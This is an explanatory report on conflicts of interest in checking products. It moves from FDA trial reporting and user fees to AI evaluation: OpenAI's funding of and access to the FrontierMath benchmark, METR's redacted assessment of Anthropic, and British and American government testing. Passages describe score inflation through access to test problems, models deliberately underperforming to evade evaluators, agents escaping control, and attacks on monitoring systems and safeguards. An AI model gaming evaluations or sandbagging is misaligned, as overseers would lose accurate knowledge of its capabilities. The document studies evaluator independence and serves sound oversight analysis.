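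In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register many clinical trials and report their results, under Title VIII of the FDA Amendments Act (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). Sponsors must generally submit results within a year of finishing a trial, whether or not a journal accepts an article about it. Phase 1 trials are exempt. Regulators were slow to put the reporting rules into practice. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, which runs the tracking website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, treats them as effective for trials whose results were due after January 2018.

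Many sponsors still do not comply. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 per cent of the studies very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the register. On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some of the trials were publicly funded, however, so university researchers neglect the duty too. A few recipients may have already submitted results that were still going through the National Library of Medicine's quality check.

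The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for overdue trial results, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a one-year delay could cost $3.65 million. In practice the agency prefers to send letters. By 2022 the government could have claimed more than $5 billion in fines but had not collected them, which Turner and colleagues attribute to a lack of political will. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reported that the most recent formal notices went to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October.

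Companies give the FDA the results of their failed trials because they cannot get approval otherwise. They have no comparable incentive to report results to the public register. By the time the results of a late-stage trial are due there, the company may already be selling the drug, or may have abandoned it and want nothing more from the agency.

Even so, the 2007 law may have helped. It took effect between Turner's older and newer groups of antidepressants, and Turner's team thought the new policies had probably played a major part in the improvement. But the team acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of the improvement anyway. With only four newer drugs to study, the team could not separate these causes.

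### Should companies pay the regulator?

Drug companies also help fund the FDA through fees they pay under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Under the same arrangement, the agency commits to targets for how quickly it reviews applications. Congress renews the arrangement every five years. The current version expires on 30 September 2027, and the proposed successor would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. A senior FDA official said in November 2026 that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

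Supporters of the fees argue that slow reviews harm patients by keeping effective drugs from them, and that the fees pay for the staff needed to speed reviews up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives the figures most favourable to this view. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70 per cent of new medicines reached patients abroad first. Standard approvals now take a median of 12 months, and about 70 per cent of new medicines win approval first in the United States. By law, the fees may only add to the money Congress provides, not replace it. Since 2002 the FDA has also been able to spend some of the fees on monitoring side effects after a drug goes on sale.

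The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees with the whole change. It also compares an average with a median, and a few very slow reviews would barely affect the median. The improvement is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest.

Supporters can also point out that a company's fee does not depend on whether its drug is approved. The FDA sets each year's fee rates in advance, based on its resources and the number of applications it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* describes. The FDA also meets its review-time target whether it approves or refuses a drug, as long as it decides within ten months.

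The objection to the fees is more about the FDA's dependence on the whole industry than about any single payment. The agency needs the money to keep its reviewers, so it has a reason to keep drug companies content, and it has to negotiate terms with them again every five years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that reviews would slow if the fees lapsed. It also complains that the FDA sends too many refusal letters about drugs it later approves, and supports an outside assessment of how the agency handles first applications. That complaint may be fair when the refusal was over a factory problem that an earlier meeting could have solved. But if companies can question the number of refusals while negotiating the agency's funding, a reviewer with doubts about a drug may feel some pressure to approve it. The targets also put the FDA's reviewers under time pressure, while companies are late with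 hundreds of the follow-up studies they owe.

The fees give the FDA a conflict of interest, but a milder one than a laboratory has when it depends on a manufacturer for its next contract. A manufacturer that dislikes a laboratory's findings can hire another laboratory, but it has no other American regulator to turn to if it dislikes the FDA's decision. Funding the agency entirely from taxes would remove the industry's bargaining power over fees, though companies could still lobby Congress, which controls the budget. Faster reviews do not show whether the fees have made the FDA more lenient. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often drugs approved with and without the pressure of fees and deadlines later turned out to be dangerous.

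## FrontierMath: an AI test paid for by a company whose models it measured

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, and used it to measure models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI paid for the test, but at the time the public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Drug companies also pay for trials of their own products, but the regulator that judges those trials knows that they do.

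FrontierMath tests mathematical ability rather than safety, using several hundred original problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without solving the problems.

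### Who knew about OpenAI's money

Epoch announced the test on 7 November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had solved about 25 per cent. A few hours earlier, Epoch had revised its paper on the test to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". In the new sentence, Epoch did not mention money or say that OpenAI had access to the problems.

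In January 2025 an Epoch contractor drew attention to the connection in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

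Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, so the agreement must have existed by then, though Epoch did not give its date. OpenAI consented shortly before it unveiled o3.

Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors. The contractor believed that most contributors took this to mean no AI company would see their work. All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay* reported that Carina Hong had spoken to six contributors who had not known of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of the six might not have taken part if they had. Six is a small sample of the more than 60 contributors, but Epoch acknowledged that many had not known.

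Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The contract barred Epoch from naming its funder or disclosing OpenAI's access. Epoch conceded that it could still have told contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. Epoch was therefore responsible for leaving many contributors unaware that any AI company was involved.

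Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they start work, and to make both public. It now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access alongside the test's results. It did not promise to stop selling exclusive access, but it has ruled this out for at least one later project, a collection of unsolved problems. Companies can pay to use the programs that check solutions to these problems, and Epoch AI commits on the project's *FrontierMath* page to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

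### OpenAI's score for o3

OpenAI had measured o3's 25 per cent score itself, using problems and solutions it had. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a set of problems withheld from OpenAI. Besiroglu had written as if Epoch already had such a set, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

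According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Other forum users wanted this in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept even a written promise. Nat McAleese of OpenAI made the broader claim that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. One commenter said work on the problems began around September 2024, only three months before OpenAI unveiled o3, which gives McAleese's claim some support.

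In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, which was lower than the figure OpenAI had announced (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The difference does not show that OpenAI cheated. According to an article on BusinessGhana, OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said the released model was also different from the one OpenAI had shown in December.

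OpenAI was still able to publicise the higher of its two scores, much as a drug company might report its best outcome if no regulator held it to its trial protocol. The choice of scoring method can make a large difference. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, another OpenAI model, solved 29 per cent of the problems in the first three tiers in a single run, and 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs.

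### How access to the questions can raise a score

Even if a developer never trains a model on the test problems, it can use them to choose between versions of the model. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions, each with a 25 per cent chance of solving any given problem. The company runs all of them on the same 100 problems and keeps the one with the highest score.

The versions will average 25 correct answers, but luck will spread their scores around that average with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The highest of 20 such scores is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the average:

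25 + 1.87 × 4.3 ≈ 33

The company announces 33 per cent in good faith. On new problems of the same difficulty, the model would average 25 per cent.

Luck may matter less in practice than in this example, because some versions really are better and different versions tend to solve the same easy problems. But developers make many such choices while building a model. Access can also lead to real improvement. Several commenters on the LessWrong post worried more about this than about a false score, because a company that can test every small experiment on hard problems learns faster which methods work.

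An evaluator can detect an inflated score by holding back some problems from the developer and comparing the model's score on them with its score on the rest. If the two sets are equally hard, a much lower score on the held-back problems suggests that the developer benefited from seeing the others. But the held-back set has to be large. With 50 problems and a true ability of 25 per cent, luck gives the score a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the drop from 33 to 25 per cent in the example could easily be chance.

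### Results on shared and held-back problems

By early 2026 OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. For the 53 held-back problems in Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the problem statements but not the solutions, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. It did not receive the 20 held-back Tier 4 problems at all.

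Even those 20 could not stay completely hidden, because Epoch has to send a model the problems to test it. For *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch entered them by hand on OpenAI's ChatGPT website. To exploit this, OpenAI would have had to find the problems in its records and work out the answers.

Epoch has compared the two sets for several OpenAI models, starting with GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

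| Model and tier | Solved, solutions shared with OpenAI | Solved, held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (at least once in two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had not received, which is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning that it did no better on the problems its maker had than on the others. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the held-back problems are easier. If so, the comparison is less useful, because the greater difficulty of the shared problems could hide a modest advantage on them. A better check would be whether models from other companies,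 which had neither set, show the same gap.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI reported that the difference was not statistically significant. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −5 to +25 points, so the result is compatible with either no advantage or a large one. None of these comparisons involves o3, the model at the centre of the dispute.

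### Scores in late 2026

Errors in the problems turned out to be a bigger flaw in the test than OpenAI's access. Epoch estimated at release that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350 in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

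If the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer may be marked wrong. If a third of the problems were unusable, a model that scored 40 per cent might have solved 60 per cent of the sound ones. Keeping the problems private protected them from AI developers, but also meant few mathematicians outside Epoch could check the answers.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd did not name the tiers, but the 94 per cent almost certainly refers to Tiers 1–3. The earlier figure matches the 40.3 per cent that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.2 on those tiers, and the Tier 4 record was only 19 per cent until GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31 per cent in January. The 94 per cent score presumably comes from the corrected version of the benchmark,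 in which case some of the rise is due to better answer keys.

AI models mastered Tier 4 at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 per cent on the corrected version, or about one problem missed. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated, or too easy to distinguish the best models. The solved problems include the held-back ones, so access to solutions cannot be the main reason for the models' success.

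Epoch has since helped build a test with no answer key to share. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and four other models solved none. The list is public, so developers can practise on these problems, but a valid proof of an open conjecture is a real achievement however much the model practised.

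### Comparison with the FBI's pepper-spray tests

Epoch disclosed its funding much sooner than Ward's payments from the seller of Cap-Stun came to light. The public learned of OpenAI's support six weeks after the test was announced, and of its access to the problems about a month later. But the contract let OpenAI decide when the public could find out, and it agreed only in time for its own product launch. The delay in disclosing access mattered more for judging o3's score, because readers who knew only about the funding could still have assumed that OpenAI had never seen the problems.

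Nobody has reported a private payment to anyone at Epoch. OpenAI paid to have the test made, whereas the seller of Cap-Stun paid a company owned by Ward's wife. Epoch still had a conflict of interest as an organisation. OpenAI also commissioned the harder Tier 4 problems, so Epoch had a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied while checking OpenAI's results.

The FBI's approval also had far more potential for harm, because police sprayed people with the approved product, whereas a wrong mathematics score would mainly have misled people about how fast AI was improving. The contributors were most clearly harmed, since they could not make an informed choice about working on an OpenAI project. Some commenters feared that the test would also help OpenAI build dangerous models sooner, while another thought that informing the world about AI's progress was worth that risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI's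 funding altered any published result.

Developers want a high score in mathematics, but they may prefer a low score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Holding back some of the problems would not expose a model that deliberately did badly on all of them.

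## METR's reviews of Anthropic: outside evaluators with access to company data

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may not notice that the model is doing badly on purpose. Evaluators have a better chance if they can also read the company's records and question its staff. The non-profit METR had this kind of access at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its findings appeared on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

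### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR wanted to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could emerge before anyone has prepared for them. A pre-deployment evaluation of one finished model cannot measure how quickly developers are building its successors.

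The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and went through data on computing power, headcount and the staff's use of AI. They also saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

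The public part of METR's case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, created to combine many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, meaning that an index of progress that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. At that rate, the company made almost as much progress in the year after October 2025 as it previously made in two years.

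| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the scatter in the data under one method of analysis. Other methods give estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

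The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Progress in choosing which research question to pursue, for example, could be slower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgment to "most", not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, much as police instructors had left out the caveats in the FBI's research.

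Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores rule this out and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress had doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 units a year without it. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). METR described the 80 per cent figure as substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

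### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. At the top of the published assessment, METR states that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

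METR could therefore comment on the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that the table and METR's notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it.

For instance, much of the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. A bottleneck is anything that would keep AI from speeding up research further, such as a shortage of computing power. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from growing. This may be METR's most important finding, because it concerns the next few years, but it is also among the hardest for outsiders to assess.

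A reader can still examine how METR got from the AECI scores to 1.9, and see how much the answer changes with the method. Anyone can also compare the trend for released models with Epoch's public index. But outsiders cannot rerun the tests on models they do not have, or find out whether the records Anthropic gave METR were complete. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point when she said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

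Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR says, more cautiously, that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how it trains its models would help its rivals, and faster progress by rivals would worsen the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the redactions also keep information from investors and critics. Readers of the assessment cannot tell which of these considerations mattered to the company.

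METR had needed far fewer such warnings earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape the companies' control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pace of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than the weaknesses of its safeguards, which may explain the difference.

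### The August risk report

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public about the acceleration. In its August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure there. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said an overall factor above two seemed "plausible".

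METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but readers may take it to mean a figure well short of two. METR suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that serves as an early warning of AI-driven acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that the company had crossed this threshold by then.

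This disagreement is narrower than "twice as fast" suggests. Anthropic's August sentence was about how much AI speeds up its research, whereas METR's November estimate covers faster progress from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be above or below two.

METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the section on automated research "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey that asked its staff how they used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of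 risk.

The public also could not check the rest of Anthropic's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out, and an evaluator can fully support a company's conclusion without doing so.

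### Who decides whether the threshold is met

METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings. Anthropic wrote the safety policy and decides whether its models have met the thresholds in it. The threshold on AI-driven acceleration of progress applies even if the company only expects the acceleration and has not yet observed it.

When the assessment came out, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from reading the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. But Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current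 models".

Under the policy, the basis does not affect whether the threshold is met. But if Anthropic relies on expectations about future models, it does not have to concede that its August report was wrong about the models it already had. Relying on expectations also makes the decision harder to check. Evaluators can compare a claim about existing models with test scores, but a claim about future models depends on internal forecasts, which METR has seen but the public has not.

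The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced Anthropic, though the company could have reached the same decision without it. The filing gave the statement some legal weight, since investors can sue a company over serious misstatements in an S-1. No outside body had to approve the decision, and none could have overruled Anthropic if the company had decided that the threshold was still some way off.

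### METR's money, ties and right to publish

METR does not charge developers for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Most of its money comes from donations. METR names foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a little more. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR is unlikely to need a fee from any one developer.

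METR does accept free use of AI companies' models. The companies measure and charge for use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given METR tokens. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. At Anthropic it used them mostly to analyse data. METR discloses this support, and the FDA's rule for drug trials would probably require an investigator to disclose support of this kind.

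METR has written that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, where some of the companies' staff have desks. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

Until the publication rules changed in October 2026, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, came out on 20 October but was still subject to the older terms. Anthropic neither blocked the review nor used its right to redact any part of it. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to the wording and to one of its methods but kept all its conclusions.

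Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. However, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

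Anthropic never used its old veto, which would have let it suppress a whole review. It did use its narrower right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR thought most informative. This is probably because the October review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, whereas the November assessment drew on trade secrets and so contained more that the company wanted to remove.

Anthropic has some reason to be cautious about what information outside evaluators keep. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

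### Evaluators who charge for their work

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, normally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. It argues that evaluators should earn a living from their work, as people in larger and older industries do. The safeguards in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) resemble some of those in drug research:

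- Apollo accepts no payment that depends on the outcome.
- Outside its contracts, it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its evaluation.

These rules remove the crudest incentive, a bonus for a favourable verdict, but evaluators can still hope for another contract. METR receives no fee, but it could lose its access and free tokens, and much of its work on unreleased models would stop without them.

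An advantage of charging developers is that an evaluator can grow with demand, rather than examine only as many companies as its donors will fund. Charging also makes developers pay at least part of the cost of checking their products, instead of leaving it all to charities.

Apollo is also more reserved about publication. It starts each new project at its tightest level of secrecy and requires a reason to relax it, because some findings could help people cause harm. This policy would be sensible for a method of making a model misbehave, but it means readers cannot be sure they will hear about every important result.

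### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job because it was too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic wanted it.

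Gyges argued that accountants' rules on closeness to clients would probably disqualify METR's staff, and called free tokens a form of payment because tokens are what AI companies sell. Gyges also linked some of METR's money to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the organisation from which METR split off, and more recently paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspected that the money was meant for METR all along, but acknowledged having no proof.

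METR's published policies address part of this. It refuses money from the companies and their employees, and it had itself disclosed the social ties that Gyges objected to. But disclosing those ties does not make evaluators impartial, and the rule on donations does not cover a fund whose backers own shares in a developer. Independence rules for accountants would probably be stricter.

METR's record is better evidence that the ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and criticised the wording of the August one. In March, a METR employee who had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems reported several new weaknesses. This doesn't show what an evaluator without those ties would have found with the same access, but an organisation mainly trying to please Anthropic is unlikely to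 have published these findings.

METR might also be biased toward finding rapid acceleration. It exists to warn people about dangerous AI, and its donors support it for that reason, so such evidence could help it raise money. However, Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Unlike the seller of Cap-Stun, which simply wanted the FBI to approve its spray, Anthropic also has mixed interests, because fast progress attracts investors but invites regulation.

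Gyges's argument about size is stronger. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic had thousands. Two and a half people could study one question for eleven weeks, but they could not follow everything the company did, and METR has not claimed that they could. It had written earlier that it did not intend to claim to have audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. After a first review of this kind in 2025, it warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them. Gyges's complaint about the comparison with bank supervisors therefore applies more to Amodei than to METR.

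METR has no answer to the objection about authority, because Anthropic invited it in and can withdraw the invitation, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should read the unredacted assessment. That would let them see the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. They would still need specialists to interpret it, and many of the best-informed specialists work for the developers or have close ties to people who do.

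## Government testing: the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart

METR works at Anthropic by invitation. A government could give its own testers a legal right of access, but Britain and the United States have so far relied on developers' consent. Neither country's testing institute can order a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It is therefore part of the government and publicly funded. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on security risks, such as the use of AI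 to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems and commit fraud.

The institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It has tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google DeepMind gave it early access to Gemini 3. Developers also let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, so it can measure a model's full capabilities. In one 2026 investigation, its researchers could read each model's full chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers.

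In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under this approach, a financial regulator might deal with a bank that uses AI badly, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a developer may release the model. The government gave a similar answer in April 2026 and added that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament).

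A member of the House of Lords argued that this was not enough. The peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, some of which could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. In the exchange, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may still have acted on the findings. Another minister had told Parliament in March that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had dealt with "a large number" of weaknesses found by the institute before releasing their models (Parallel Parliament). But outsiders cannot check whether the weaknesses the peer described were among those fixed. If they were not, the institute was in the same position as Porton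 Down when the Home Office set aside its advice on the solvent in CS spray.

It is also hard to find out which developers cooperate. In January 2026 a minister was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had. The minister declined to give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a company had refused access, the public might not have known. The MP Anneliese Dodds later complained that the institute's work had not stopped xAI's model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). The institute may have missed the problem, warned xAI about it or never received the model. Each would call for a different remedy, but the government's silence makes it impossible to tell which happened.

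The institute publishes many of its results in blog posts and technical reports. A minister told the Lords that it publishes its findings "so that we can all take account of them" (Westminster Brief). But it does not publish everything promptly. For example, in a 2026 post on the gap between the best models and those anyone can download, it compared its new results with "internal evaluations" from the year before.

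### The American centre

The American centre also depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre may test their models before and after release, and the companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. The five companies with agreements did not include Meta, so Tom's Hardware overstated participation when it concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

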